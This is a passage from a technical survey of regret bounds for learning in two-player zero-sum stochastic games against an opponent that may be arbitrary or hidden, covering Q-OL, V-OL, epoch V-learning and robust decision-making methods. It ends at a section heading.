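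The bound holds against any opponent who learns from the history. If the opponent also uses posterior sampling, with independent draws, the same expression bounds the absolute value of the regret. This is because each player's sampling limits how far the average payoff can move from the value of the game in the other player's favor.

The paper tests the learner on a pursuit game. Two players move on a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around, and the learner's payoff is its distance from the opponent. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.75. Episodes last 10 steps, and the results are averages of 50 runs. The learner's regret was highest against an opponent who knew the game and played its equilibrium, and lowest against one who used fictitious play, meaning a best response to the learner's past action frequencies in an estimated model. Against a copy of itself, the learner's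 regret stayed close to zero. The theorem excludes opponents who know the game, so the experiment goes beyond the proof.

The experiment does not test the size of the bound. With 81 states and four actions per player, the bound $37HS\sqrt{ABHK\log(SABHK)}$ drops below the largest possible regret, 10 per episode, only after about 50 billion episodes. The learner also had an easier problem than the one in the theorem, because it knew the payoffs and knew that each player's moves affect only that player's position.

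### Q-learning with a visible opponent

Both optimistic planning and posterior sampling must solve a whole game whenever the policy changes. Q-learning avoids this by updating one entry at a time. Tian and colleagues adapt Nash Q-learning, the self-play algorithm with a joint table, to an outside opponent. Their version, Q-OL, keeps only the upper estimates. After each step, it updates the entry for the pair of actions played, using the same rule as before with a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{H^3/t}$ on the $t$-th visit. It then solves the matrix of upper estimates at that state as an ordinary zero-sum game and plays the learner's half of the solution.

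This fixes Nash-VI's failure against an uncooperative opponent. When the pair (2,2) is untried at state X of the two-step game and the opponent always picks 1, Nash-VI loses there every time. Q-OL's upper estimates there are 1 for equal picks and 0 for different ones. It solves this matrix as matching pennies, so it picks each action with probability 1/2 and wins half the time. In general, whatever the opponent picks, the learner's mixture earns at least the value of the estimated matrix, unless the estimate for some pair that occurs is too high, in which case the update lowers that estimate.

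Tian and colleagues state a regret of $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^5SABK})$ with high probability, where $S$ counts the states per step, but one step of their proof fails against weak opponents. Because of the learning rate, an overestimate can grow by a factor of $1+1/H$ as it passes from one step of the game to the step before. The proof therefore requires the upper estimates to approach the value of the game in the states that occur. They try to show this by treating the difference between the value of a state and the equilibrium Q-value of the pair played there as mean-zero noise, which is correct when both players follow the equilibrium but not when the opponent plays badly.

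Suppose the opponent always picks action 1 at X from the start. The estimates for its other action never fall, the learner settles on action 1, and the upper estimate for X stays at 1 although the value of X is 1/2. This gap, multiplied by $1/H$ in every episode, can add a term proportional to $K$. The bound may still be true, but it has no proof for these opponents. The $\sqrt K$ rate does not depend on this bound, since the model-based algorithm OMNI-VI-online by Xie and colleagues also achieves it, with higher powers of $S$, $A$ and $B$.

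If the Q-OL bound is right, it is smaller than the bound for episodic posterior sampling in large games. A game with $S$ different states at each step has $HS$ states in total, so the posterior-sampling bound becomes $S\sqrt{H^5ABK}$, which is larger than the Q-OL bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$. When the same states and transition probabilities recur at every step, posterior sampling can pool its data across steps, and its bound is smaller than the Q-OL bound if $S < H^2$.

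Cravic, Gast and Gaujal (2023), in *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective*, extend Q-learning to games without restarts. Their algorithm, DONQ-learning, discounts future payoffs by a factor of $1-1/L$ per step, although the actual objective is undiscounted. Total discounted payoffs are at most $L$, so the algorithm can store Q-values for them. Discounting introduces an error of at most $D/L$ per step. It also solves the problem in Q-OL's proof. The learning rate enlarges each estimate by a factor of at most $1+1/L$ as it passes back a step, and the discount shrinks it by a factor of $1-1/L$. The product is below 1, so persistent overestimates do no harm.

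A larger $L$ reduces the cost of discounting but makes the discounted game slower to learn, with a cost of about $D\sqrt{SABLT}$. With the best choice of $L$, the expected regret is of order

$$D\,(SAB)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

apart from logarithms, and unlike the Bayesian bounds this holds for every game with finite diameter. The algorithm needs an upper bound on $D$ as an input.

Cravic and colleagues prove only a weaker high-probability rate of $T^{3/4}$ for the regret of a single run. The difficulty again comes from a weak opponent, against whom the estimates at the pairs played can be wrong by as much as $L$. These errors average out in expectation, but their random fluctuations can add up to about $L\sqrt T$ in one run.

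DONQ-learning stores a fixed number of values per entry, while a model needs up to $S$ transition probabilities for each. At every step, DONQ-learning solves one matrix game instead of the whole stochastic game. Its expected regret grows with $T$ at the same rate as UCSG's bound under finite diameter and, ignoring constants and logarithms, is smaller when $S$ exceeds $D^2$.

### Why the opponent's actions appear in every bound

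| Algorithm | Restarts | Regret, up to logarithms | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSG, ergodicity | No | $D^3S^5AB+DS\sqrt{ABT}$ | High probability, every game |
| UCSG, finite diameter | No | $(DS^2ABT^2)^{1/3}$ | High probability, every game |
| DONQ-learning | No | $D(SABT^2)^{1/3}$ | Expected, every game |
| PSRL-ZSG | No | $WS\sqrt{ABT}$ | Average over the prior |
| Episodic posterior sampling | Yes | $HS\sqrt{ABHK}$ | Average over the prior |
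| Q-OL | Yes | $\sqrt{H^5SABK}$ | High probability, with the gap in the proof |

Every bound in the table contains $B$, because each algorithm learns about each pair of actions separately. The estimation errors over $T$ steps then add up to about $\sqrt{SABT}$, as with the joint tables in self-play. The learner cannot prevent an opponent with many actions from repeatedly moving play to pairs with little data.

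The factor disappears if the opponent never changes its policy, because the learner then faces a one-player problem. Jafarnia Jahromi and colleagues note that a standard one-player algorithm has Bayesian regret $\tilde O(DS\sqrt{AT})$ in this case, where $A$ is the number of the learner's own actions. The algorithm does not work against an opponent who may change its policy, because the averages the learner has recorded for its own actions may no longer apply.

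The dependence on $B$ matters most with several opponents, because a learner who wants protection against all of them together must treat them as one player whose actions are all the combinations of theirs. Five opponents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations, which multiplies a bound that grows with $\sqrt B$ by about 316. Tian and colleagues attribute this dependence to the table of action pairs rather than to the game itself, since the separate tables of Nash V-learning have no columns for the opponent's actions.

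## An opponent whose moves are hidden: value learning

After each step, a learner that cannot see the opponent's moves knows only the state, its own action, its payoff and the next state. It therefore cannot group its observations by pairs of actions, as every algorithm for visible moves does. It can still learn which of its own actions do well, but not the payoffs and transition probabilities for each pair of actions.

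### Why the transitions stay unknown

Suppose the two-step game runs for 1,000,000 episodes. In the first 10,000, the opponent picks 1 at the start with probability 0.3 and follows its equilibrium policy at the second step, mixing evenly at X and picking 2 at Y. The learner explores during these episodes by mixing evenly at every state. It finds that picking 1 at the start leads to X in 30% of cases and picking 2 in 70%, that either pick wins half the time at X, and that neither pick wins at Y. If these frequencies were properties of the game, always picking 2 at the start would earn 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.35 per episode, more than the game's value of 1/4.

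But the opponent controls the frequencies. Once the learner commits to 2, the opponent picks 1 at the start every time, so play always goes to Y and the learner earns nothing in the remaining 990,000 episodes. Its Nash-value regret is about 247,500.

If the moves had been visible, the same 10,000 episodes would have shown that equal picks lead to X and different picks to Y, and the learner could have secured 1/4 from then on. With hidden moves, more exploration would not have helped, because a game in which chance alone sends pick 2 to X 70% of the time produces the same observations, and in that game the commitment is right. Tian and colleagues conclude that no algorithm that explores first and commits later can have regret that grows more slowly than $K$. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, add that past data cannot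 rule out any transition probabilities, because a hidden move that the opponent has not used yet could produce them.

### V-OL

Bai and colleagues designed Nash V-learning for self-play, but it does not need to see the opponent's moves, because its bandit algorithms use only the learner's own actions, its payoffs and the states it reaches. Half of its guarantee also holds against an arbitrary opponent, namely that the estimate $\overline V_h(s)$ stays above the value of the state with high probability. This is because the equilibrium mixture would have earned at least that value on every past visit, whatever the opponent did, and the bandit's shortfall against the best fixed action is at most the bonuses.

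The other half, that the estimates come close to what the learner earns, relied on the opponent running the same algorithm. Tian and colleagues therefore change the parameters. Their algorithm, V-OL, uses

$$\alpha_t=\frac{GH+1}{GH+t},\qquad \eta_t=\sqrt{\frac{GH\log A}{At}},\qquad \beta_t\propto\sqrt{\frac{GH^3A}{t}},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate at the $t$-th visit, $\eta_t$ controls how strongly the bandit reacts to losses, $\beta_t$ is the bonus up to logarithms, and $G\ge1$ is a number to be tuned.

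With $G=1$ the learning rate is the one from self-play. A larger $G$ gives recent visits more weight. In a game of ten steps, the hundredth visit to a state gets a weight of 0.1 when $G=1$ and about 0.5 when $G=10$. Roughly, the estimate depends on the latest $1/(GH)$ of the visits. A larger $G$ therefore makes the estimate follow changes in the opponent's play faster but also makes it noisier, so the bonus has to be larger by a factor of $\sqrt G$.

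V-OL also omits the certified policies of Nash V-learning, because it only has to earn enough reward while it plays. It needs memory proportional to $SAH$ instead of $KSAH$, where $S$ is the number of states per step.

### Where the linear term comes from

Let $\delta_h^k$ be the learner's value estimate for the state it reaches at step $h$ of episode $k$, minus its true expected return from that state, $V_h^{\mu^k,\nu^k}$. The estimates lie above the value of the game, so the Nash-value regret is at most $\sum_k\delta_1^k$.

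Each estimate is a weighted average of past outcomes plus bonuses, where an outcome is a payoff plus the estimate of the next state. When we add up the estimates over all episodes, each outcome appears again at every later visit to the same state, and its weights total at most $1+\frac{1}{GH}$. Leaving aside random noise, an outcome exceeds the learner's true expected payoff by $\delta_{h+1}^k$. So, if $t_k$ counts the visits to the state up to episode $k$,

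$$\sum_k\delta_h^k\;\lesssim\;\sum_k\left[\sqrt{\frac{GH^3A}{t_k}}+\Big(1+\frac1{GH}\Big)\delta_{h+1}^k+\frac{1}{GH}V_h^{\mu^k,\nu^k}\right].$$

In self-play, the opponent's table cancels the last term. Here a fraction $1/(GH)$ of the payoff is left over. The payoff is at most $H$, so the remainder is at most $1/G$ per step and $KH/G$ over the whole run. The bonuses at one step add up to about $\sqrt{GH^3SAK}$, and the factor $1+\frac1{GH}$ compounds over $H$ steps to at most $e$ because $G\ge1$. Apart from logarithms and a term $H^2S$ for first visits, Tian and colleagues therefore get

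$$\mathrm{NR}(K)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{GH^5SAK}+\frac{KH}{G}.$$

With $G=1$ the second term is $KH$, which is the largest regret possible, since no episode pays more than $H$. The bound then says nothing. The two terms are equal when $G=\frac1H\left(\frac{K}{SA}\right)^{1/3}$, which gives

$$\mathrm{NR}(K)\le\tilde O\left(H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}\right).$$

This choice requires $K\ge H^3SA$, and for smaller $K$ the bound exceeds $KH$ anyway. With ten steps, ten states per step and ten actions, the threshold is 100,000 episodes. For 100 million episodes, the best $G$ is 10, and the bound, ignoring constants and logarithms, is 1 unit of payoff per episode out of a possible 10. The algorithm has to know $K$ to set $G$, but it can start with a guess, then double the guess and restart each time it has played that many episodes.

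The leftover term is pessimistic for many opponents. The weights within each estimate add up to 1, so if early outcomes each get a total weight slightly above 1 across all the estimates, the latest ones get less. These effects balance when the learner's payoffs stay level, but when payoffs fall, the extra weight on the high early outcomes keeps the estimates too high.

### No dependence on the opponent's actions

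As in self-play, the learner's bound under the bandit algorithms does not depend on the number $B$ of opponent actions, so V-OL can be worth using even when the opponent's moves are visible. Ignoring constants, its bound is smaller than the $\sqrt{H^5SABK}$ stated for Q-OL as long as $K<H^3SAB^3$. In the game with $H=S=A=B=10$, this holds for fewer than 100 million episodes.

The difference is far larger with several opponents, whom the learner again treats as one. With five opponents and ten actions each, $B$ is 100,000, and Q-OL's bound becomes smaller than V-OL's only after about $10^{20}$ episodes. V-OL runs against several opponents without any change, and its memory use does not grow with their number.

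The other players' payoffs need not be the opposite of the learner's, so the benchmark becomes what the learner can secure if all the others collude against it. Tian and colleagues note that this is no larger than the learner's payoff at a Nash equilibrium of the actual game. If the others only pursue their own interests, low regret against this benchmark may be a modest achievement.

### Epochs instead of fading weights

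If the opponent never changes its policy, the learner faces an ordinary one-player problem, for which algorithms with external regret of order $\sqrt K$ exist. Against such an opponent, V-OL's bound is still $K^{2/3}$, and Tian and colleagues left open whether V-learning could do better.

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues showed that it can. They started from Mao, Yang and colleagues' simpler version of V-learning, which *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had analysed for self-play. This version divides the visits to each state into epochs of growing length and weights all visits within an epoch equally. Equal weights allow any standard bandit algorithm, whereas weighted averages like those in Nash V-learning need one with a guarantee for weighted regret.

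At each state and step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start a fresh bandit algorithm, with all actions equally likely.
2. Use it for one epoch. Its feedback is the payoff plus the current estimate of the next state. The state's own estimate does not change during the epoch.
3. When the epoch ends after $n$ visits, set the estimate to the average feedback in that epoch plus a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt n$.
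4. Begin a new epoch, longer than the last by a factor of $1+\eta$.

The growth factor $\eta$ (unrelated to the bandit's $\eta_t$) sets how much old data the estimate uses. With $\eta=0.1$, an epoch of 1,000 visits follows about 10,000 earlier visits, which the estimate no longer uses. Mao and colleagues fix $\eta=1/H$. Liu and colleagues allow smaller values, which have the same role as a larger $G$ in V-OL.

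They also measure how much the opponent's play varies. Recall that the empirical Nash value limits the opponent, state by state, to the policies it actually used. Let $\nu_h^{\star}(\cdot\mid s)$ be the mixture of those policies that is worst for the learner at $s$, given the empirical values of the next states. Then

$$C=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{TV}\left(\nu_h^k(\cdot\mid s_h^k),\,\nu_h^{\star}(\cdot\mid s_h^k)\right),$$

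where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. $C$ is 0 for an opponent with a fixed policy and at most $HK$ for any opponent. For $\eta$ between $S/K$ and $1/H$, with $S$ now counting the states over all steps, epoch V-learning satisfies

$$\mathrm{ENR}(K)\le\tilde O\left(\eta H^3C+\sqrt{\frac{H^4SAK}{\eta}}\right),$$

or $\tilde O(\eta C+\sqrt{K/\eta})$ if we keep only $\eta$, $C$ and $K$.

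The second term is the price of starting over. Each state has about $\log K/\eta$ epochs, and every fresh bandit has to find the good actions again. To see where the first term comes from, let $n_j$ be the length of the $j$-th of $J$ epochs at some state, $U_j$ the estimate computed at its end, and $v$ the empirical Nash value there. During epoch $j$ the algorithm relies on $U_{j-1}$, while the feedback it receives averages about $U_j$, apart from the bonus. The total excess is

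$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}n_j(U_{j-1}-U_j)=n_1(U_0-v)+\sum_{j=1}^{J-1}(n_{j+1}-n_j)(U_j-v)-n_J(U_J-v).$$

The last term is at most zero because the estimates lie above $v$. The terms from successive epochs mostly cancel, leaving a remainder only because the epochs grow, with $n_{j+1}-n_j\approx\eta n_j$. So the regret includes only a fraction $\eta$ of the distance between the estimates and the benchmark. That distance may never shrink, because an opponent who plays badly keeps the learner's outcomes above $v$. But Liu and colleagues show that, apart from noise, the distances add up to at most about $H^2C$ at each step.

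### How the rate follows the opponent

Against a fixed opponent, $C=0$ and setting $\eta=1/H$ gives a regret of $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^5SAK})$. Empirical Nash-value regret equals external regret in this case, so the result answers the question that Tian and colleagues left open. When $C>0$, the best $\eta$ is the smaller of $1/H$ and a term of order $K^{1/3}C^{-2/3}$, and the regret is of order $\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3}$, where both orders omit factors of $H$, $S$ and $A$. Without those factors, the bound for a million episodes is about 1,000 for $C=0$, 5,600 for $C=100{,}000$ and 11,000 for $C=1{,}000{,}000$. The rate stays at $\sqrt K$ up to $C\approx\sqrt K$ and rises to $K^{2/3}$, the rate of V-OL, when $C$ is of order $K$.

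The learner does not know $C$ in advance, and $C$ can be large even when the opponent is easy to follow. Suppose the opponent in the two-step game always picks 1 in the first half of the episodes and always picks 2 in the second half. Its worst mixture at the start is even, and each of its two policies is at distance 1/2 from that mixture, so $C$ is at least $K/2$ even though the opponent changes its policy only once.

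Liu and colleagues handle both problems by restarting the algorithm. The learner can compute how much less it has earned than its estimates for the first step predicted. If this shortfall passes a threshold modelled on the second term of the bound, $C$ must be too large for the current $\eta$, and the learner starts again from scratch. The restarts come in blocks $b=1,2,\dots$, and each block has two parts:

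1. Up to $4^b$ runs with $\eta=1/H$. With high probability, such a run ends only if the opponent has changed its policy during it.
2. One run with $\eta=4^{-b}/H$ (or $S/K$ if that is larger), which tolerates a larger $C$. If this run ends too, the next block begins.

The $4^b$ short runs together cost about as much as the single run that follows them, so the learner loses little by trying both. If $L$ is one more than the number of times the opponent changes its policy, the regret is

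$$\mathrm{ENR}(K)\le\tilde O\left(\min\left\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\;\sqrt{LK}\right\}\right)$$

without any knowledge of $C$ or $L$. For the opponent who changes once, $L=2$, and with a million episodes $\sqrt{LK}$ is about 1,400, where the bound based on $C$ is about 9,000. The theorem assumes that the opponent's policies do not depend on the learner's past actions, and the paper proves similar results for opponents who react.

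In 2021, Wei and Luo published an algorithm that already achieved the $\sqrt{LK}$ part under a stricter measure of regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each episode separately. No algorithm can keep this stricter regret below linear growth against every opponent, whereas the restarted epoch method's regret, under the weaker measure, never grows faster than $K^{2/3}$.

### Why the estimates lag

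All these methods learn the value of each state from past visits and pass it back one step. If the opponent starts playing better at the second step, the feedback to the first step still uses the old, favourable estimate.

In their November paper, Liu and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with an example stated in losses, which the learner wants to keep low. Take a two-step game in which play reaches the same second-step state in every one of 1,000,000 episodes. The loss there is 0 in the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in the last 10,000. Suppose the learner estimates the loss by its running average and updates it after every visit. After $j$ of the bad episodes the average is

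$$\frac{j}{990{,}000+j},$$

which never exceeds 1%. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the feedback to the first step therefore contains at most 100 units of loss (the exact sum is about 50), while the learner really loses 10,000. If another first-step action had led to a harmless state, the learner would have had almost no reason to try it.

A shorter memory reduces the lag but makes the learner pay more for relearning. Suppose each epoch has about $W$ visits. After a change, the old estimate can stay in use for up to $W$ episodes, which costs about $W$. A fresh bandit loses about $\sqrt W$ before it has found the good actions, and there are $K/W$ epochs, which costs about $K/\sqrt W$ in total. With $K=1{,}000{,}000$ and constants left out:

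| Epoch length $W$ | Cost of reacting late | Cost of relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 |

The best compromise is $W=K^{2/3}$, and both costs are then $K^{2/3}$.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a proof for epoch V-learning with a fixed $\eta$. For every $K$ and every $\eta$ up to 1/2, they construct a small game with two steps and an opponent against whom the expected Nash-value regret is at least $K^{2/3}/192$. The construction depends on $\eta$:

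- If $\eta\le K^{-1/3}$, no epoch is longer than $4K^{2/3}$ visits. The opponent never changes its policy, and one of the learner's three first-step actions is worse than the others by $1/(48K^{1/3})$. With a million episodes that is 1/4,800, far too small a difference to detect in 40,000 noisy observations. The learner picks the bad action in at least a quarter of the episodes on average, for at least one choice of which action is bad.
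- If $\eta>K^{-1/3}$, epochs grow long. One first-step action leads to a risky state and the other two to a safe one. Both are harmless until the opponent switches policy, after which the risky state costs 1 per visit. The learner keeps going there at the old rate until the epoch at that state ends, and for some switching time this costs at least $\eta K/90$.

The constants are small, so for a million episodes the theorem guarantees a regret of only about 52. But it does establish the growth rate, which no choice of $\eta$ made in advance can improve, even if $K$ is known.

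The result does not cover the version with restarts, because both constructions use an opponent who changes policy at most once, and the restarted algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt K$ against such an opponent. It also does not cover V-OL, whose weights fade gradually. Liu and colleagues still consider the difficulty intrinsic to learning values step by step. Each state's estimate is learned separately, so the estimates may not agree with the total loss of the policy that the learner plays over a whole episode. Their algorithm controls this disagreement directly and has regret of order $\sqrt K$ against every opponent.

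## Reaching the square-root rate when moves are hidden

V-OL and epoch V-learning learn the value of each state separately, and their worst-case bounds grow as $K^{2/3}$. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, reach the square-root rate against an opponent who sees the learner's action before replying. This advantage lowers the benchmark. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues reached the square-root rate for simultaneous moves. The two methods that reach this rate choose the policy for a whole episode at once, and neither is practical to run.

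### Models that allow a set of outcomes

Much of learning theory assumes that each action has one fixed distribution of outcomes, which the learner can estimate. Appel and Kosoy instead assign to each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions, which contains every mixture of its members. After the learner acts, nature (their name for whatever produces the outcome) may choose any distribution in $M(a)$, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities describe a household robot's own movements fairly well, but no single distribution describes how the people around it behave.

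Let $r(a,o)$, between 0 and 1, be the payoff when action $a$ has outcome $o$. The guarantee of an action is its worst average payoff,

$$f^M(a)=\min_{\xi\in M(a)}\;\mathbb E_{o\sim\xi}\,[r(a,o)],$$

and the maximin value of the model is $\max_a f^M(a)$. The regret over $T$ rounds is $T$ times this value minus the learner's expected earnings, in the worst case over all the ways nature can behave within the sets.

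Suppose the learner has two levers, and a model requires only that the left lever pay 1 with probability at least 0.6. The maximin value is 0.6, and nature may choose a probability of 0.6 in one round and 0.9 in the next. If the probability is always at least 0.8, a model that requires at least 0.8 is also true. A regret bound that covers both models then measures the learner's regret against 0.8. So the learner profits from a weak opponent, provided some model in the class captures the weakness.

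In an episodic game, a round is an episode, the action is a Markov policy, and the outcome is the sequence of states, moves and payoffs, so $T$ counts episodes.

### Actions that either earn or inform

In each round the learner has an estimate $\bar M$, which gives a single distribution $\bar M(a)$ for each action $a$. If a model guarantees much more than the learner expects to earn, the learner's actions should at least produce evidence for or against that model. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient measures how well some mixture of actions can do this.

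The definition needs a distance between distributions. The squared Hellinger distance is $D^2(\xi,\xi')=1-\sum_o\sqrt{\xi(o)\,\xi'(o)}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Write $D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))$ for the squared distance from the estimate to the nearest distribution in the model's set. For a class $\mathcal H$ of models, the coefficient is

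$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar M)=\min_{p}\max_{\omega}\Big\{\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}f^M(a')-f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb E\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

Here $p$ is the learner's mixture of actions, $\omega$ gives the models non-negative weights that add up to at most 1, and each expectation is a weighted sum over models and actions. The learner picks $p$, and then an imaginary adversary puts weight on the models whose guarantees most exceed the estimated payoff of $p$. The constraint limits the weight on models that playing $p$ would soon distinguish from the estimate. The coefficient is "fuzzy" because a model far from the estimate still counts, in proportion to the weight the constraint allows it.

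Suppose we estimate that each lever pays half the time, and let $\varepsilon^2=0.001$. Under one model the left lever pays with probability at least 0.6, and under a second model the right lever does. If the learner always pulled the left lever, the second model would be at distance zero, and its full excess of 0.1 would count toward the coefficient. If the learner pulls each lever half the time, both models are at an average squared distance of about 0.0025. The adversary can then put a total weight of only 0.4 on them, and the coefficient falls to 0.04.

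The coefficient also determines which classes are learnable. Appel and Kosoy show that if its largest value over all estimates shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep its worst-case regret below order $T^q$ for any $q<1$.

### The estimator as a betting market

The estimates come from an imaginary betting market. Each model in the class has a bettor with some wealth, and the market's prediction for an action is the estimate $\widehat M_t(a)$. When outcome $o$ occurs, a bettor's wealth is multiplied by

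$$\sqrt{\frac{\xi(o)}{\widehat M_t(a)(o)}}+D^2\big(\widehat M_t(a)\to M(a)\big),$$

where $\xi$ is the distribution in the bettor's set that lies nearest to the market's prediction. The market chooses the prediction that minimises the wealth-weighted distance to all the bettors' sets, plus a small term described below. Appel and Kosoy prove that total wealth then stays the same whatever the outcome.

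Take a market that predicts 0.5 for the left lever and a bettor whose model requires at least 0.6. A win multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.10 and a loss by 0.90. If the lever really pays 60% of the time, the wealth grows by about 2% per round on average. This cannot continue, because no bettor can own more than the total, so the market must move towards the true model's set. For a finite class of $|\mathcal H|$ models, the squared distances to any true model, averaged over the learner's mixture, add up to at most

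$$\beta=\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 models and $\delta=0.01$ this is about 12, however long the market runs.

The market's predictions can be too optimistic even when their distance from the model's set is small. Suppose the true model requires a payoff of at least 0.7, the actual payoff is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction lies inside the model's set, so its distance is zero, but it overstates the payoff by 0.1 in every round. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who gains whenever the payoff is lower than predicted. This bettor accounts for the extra term in the market's rule and limits the total overstatement to an amount $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt T$.

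### From estimates to decisions

The complete algorithm sets $\varepsilon^2=\beta/T$ and repeats four steps:

1. Take the market's current estimate.
2. Choose the mixture $p$ that attains the minimum in the fuzzy coefficient, counting only models not yet rejected.
3. Draw an action from $p$, observe the outcome and update the bettors' wealth.
4. Reject every model whose accumulated squared distance from the estimates exceeds $\beta$.

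Its regret against any true model is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ is the largest coefficient over all estimates. The factor 2 comes from a short calculation. In a round where the true model lies within $\varepsilon^2$ of the estimate, the learner's expected shortfall is at most the coefficient. If the squared distance is $j$ times as large, the true model can still receive weight $1/j$, so the shortfall is at most $j$ times the coefficient. All the distances together add up to at most $\beta=T\varepsilon^2$, so these multipliers total at most $2T$. The term $\alpha$ covers the difference between estimated and actual payoffs, and $2T\delta$ covers the chance that one of the market's bounds fails.

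### Halfspace models

For a game with $S$ states per step, the model assigns a convex set of payoffs and next states to each step, state and action. Appel and Kosoy measure distance step by step along the episode and show that a single Markov policy keeps the modified coefficient below $2\sqrt{2(HSA+1)}\,\varepsilon$.

The estimator is harder, because describing arbitrary convex sets takes infinitely many parameters. Appel and Kosoy retreat to a much smaller class. For each state and step, a partial halfspace model recommends one action, and requires only that after this action

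$$\mathbb E\,[\,r+f(s')\,]\ge c,$$

where $f$ gives each next state a number between 0 and 1 and $c$ is a constant. It places no restriction on what follows any other action. The name comes from geometry, since the distributions that satisfy one linear inequality form a halfspace.

The restriction loses no generality. Let $f$ be the true values of the next states and $c$ the value of the current state, and let the recommended action be one that secures $c$. Every choice nature can make within the original sets satisfies the inequality, so the halfspace model is true. A learner who follows the recommendations secures the value of the original game, so low regret against the halfspace model implies low regret against the original.

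Such a model has about $S$ numbers for each of $HS$ combinations of step and state, and the estimator's total error $\beta$ is accordingly of order $HS^2$, up to logarithms. Substituting it into the general bound gives

$$2T\cdot2\sqrt{2(HSA+1)}\cdot\sqrt{\beta/T}\;=\;\tilde O\left(\sqrt{HSA\cdot HS^2\cdot T}\right)=\tilde O\left(\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}\right).$$

This bound assumes that the total payoff of an episode is normalised to at most 1. If the payoff of each step can be as large as 1, the regret is $H$ times larger. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound then drops below V-OL's once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. With ten states per step and ten actions, that is 100 million episodes.

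### A lower benchmark

That comparison is misleading for games with simultaneous moves. In the tabular case, nature chooses its distribution after the learner draws an action, so the maximin value is the value of the turn-based game in which the learner moves first.

In matching pennies, that value is 0 instead of 1/2. Mixing does not help the learner, because the opponent sees the chosen action before replying. A learner who always picks 1 against an opponent who always picks 2 earns nothing in 1,000 episodes, so its Nash-value regret is 500, but its regret by Appel and Kosoy's measure is 0. In the two-step game, X and Y are both worth 0 to a learner who moves first, so the bound holds for every learner.

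Liu and colleagues pointed out in February 2026 that, for this reason, the bound does not carry over to simultaneous moves. The halfspace argument also fails there, because at X the even mixture guarantees 1/2 but no single recommended action does. The general framework could in principle describe the simultaneous game by treating every mixture as an action with its own set of outcomes. The even mixture would then have a guarantee of 1/2, but the tabular theorem does not cover such models. If the opponent sees each action before replying, the turn-based value is the right benchmark, since no learner can guarantee more.

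### Guessing the whole table of values

The November algorithm keeps the simultaneous benchmark, which Liu and colleagues state in terms of losses. In the two-step game, let the learner's loss be 0 if it wins and 1 otherwise, counted at the second step. In equilibrium the expected loss is 1/2 from X, 1 from Y and 3/4 from the start.

The algorithm keeps a list of candidate tables. Each table $v$ contains a guess $v_h(s)$ at the future loss from every state, divided by $H$ so that all entries lie between 0 and 1. The entry for the starting state is always 0, so in the two-step game a table has two free entries, whose correct values are 1/4 for X and 1/2 for Y. The list contains every such table whose entries are multiples of $1/(HK)$, so some table is almost correct in any game.

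The learner attaches three kinds of probabilities to the tables:

- A global weight $w(v)$ for each table, learned over all past episodes.
- A mixture of actions $\pi_h(a\mid s,v)$ for each table and state, learned on the assumption that the table is right.
- Local mixing weights $q_h(v\mid s)$, which the algorithm computes afresh in every episode and which can differ from state to state.

At each state, the learner draws a table using the local weights and then draws an action from that table's mixture, so it can rely on one table at X and another at Y.

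### The Bellman residual as feedback

After each episode, the algorithm checks whether each table $v$ is consistent from one step to the next. Let $Y_{v}(a)$ be the expected value of $\ell/H+v_{h+1}(s')$ after action $a$, where $\ell$ is the loss at this step and $s'$ is the next state. The Bellman residual is $Y_v(a)-v_h(s)$. A positive residual means that the table's value for $s$ is lower than the expected sum of the scaled loss and the table's value for the next state.

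For a single table, the residuals along an episode add up to the actual loss divided by $H$, because each guess is added when play reaches a state and subtracted when play leaves it. Suppose the learner loses at X. If the table's guess for X is 0, the first step has residual 0 and the second 1/2. If the guess is 1/2, the first step has residual 1/2 and the second 0. The total is 1/2 either way, but the second table assigns the loss to the action that led to X. V-learning can do this only after its estimate for X reflects the losses there.

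The feedback for table $v$ and action $a$ at a visited state is

$$g_{h,s,v,a}=\frac{q_h(v\mid s)}{w(v)}\,\big(Y_v(a)-v_h(s)\big),$$

and it is 0 at every state the episode missed. The ratio is a correction. The update averages the feedback with the global weights, while the learner plays with the local ones, and multiplying by $q/w$ turns one average into the other.

The update is online mirror descent, which moves the probabilities against the feedback while penalising large changes. Here it multiplies each action probability by $e^{-\lambda g}$ and rescales, where $\lambda$ is the learning rate. A table's global weight falls if its residuals are large under its own mixture of actions.

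The learner sees only one action and one next state, so it does not observe $Y_v(a)$ for every action $a$. It estimates the missing values with the same correction for unseen actions as Nash V-learning. One observed next state is enough to update every table, since every table contains a guess for that state.

### Three parts of the regret

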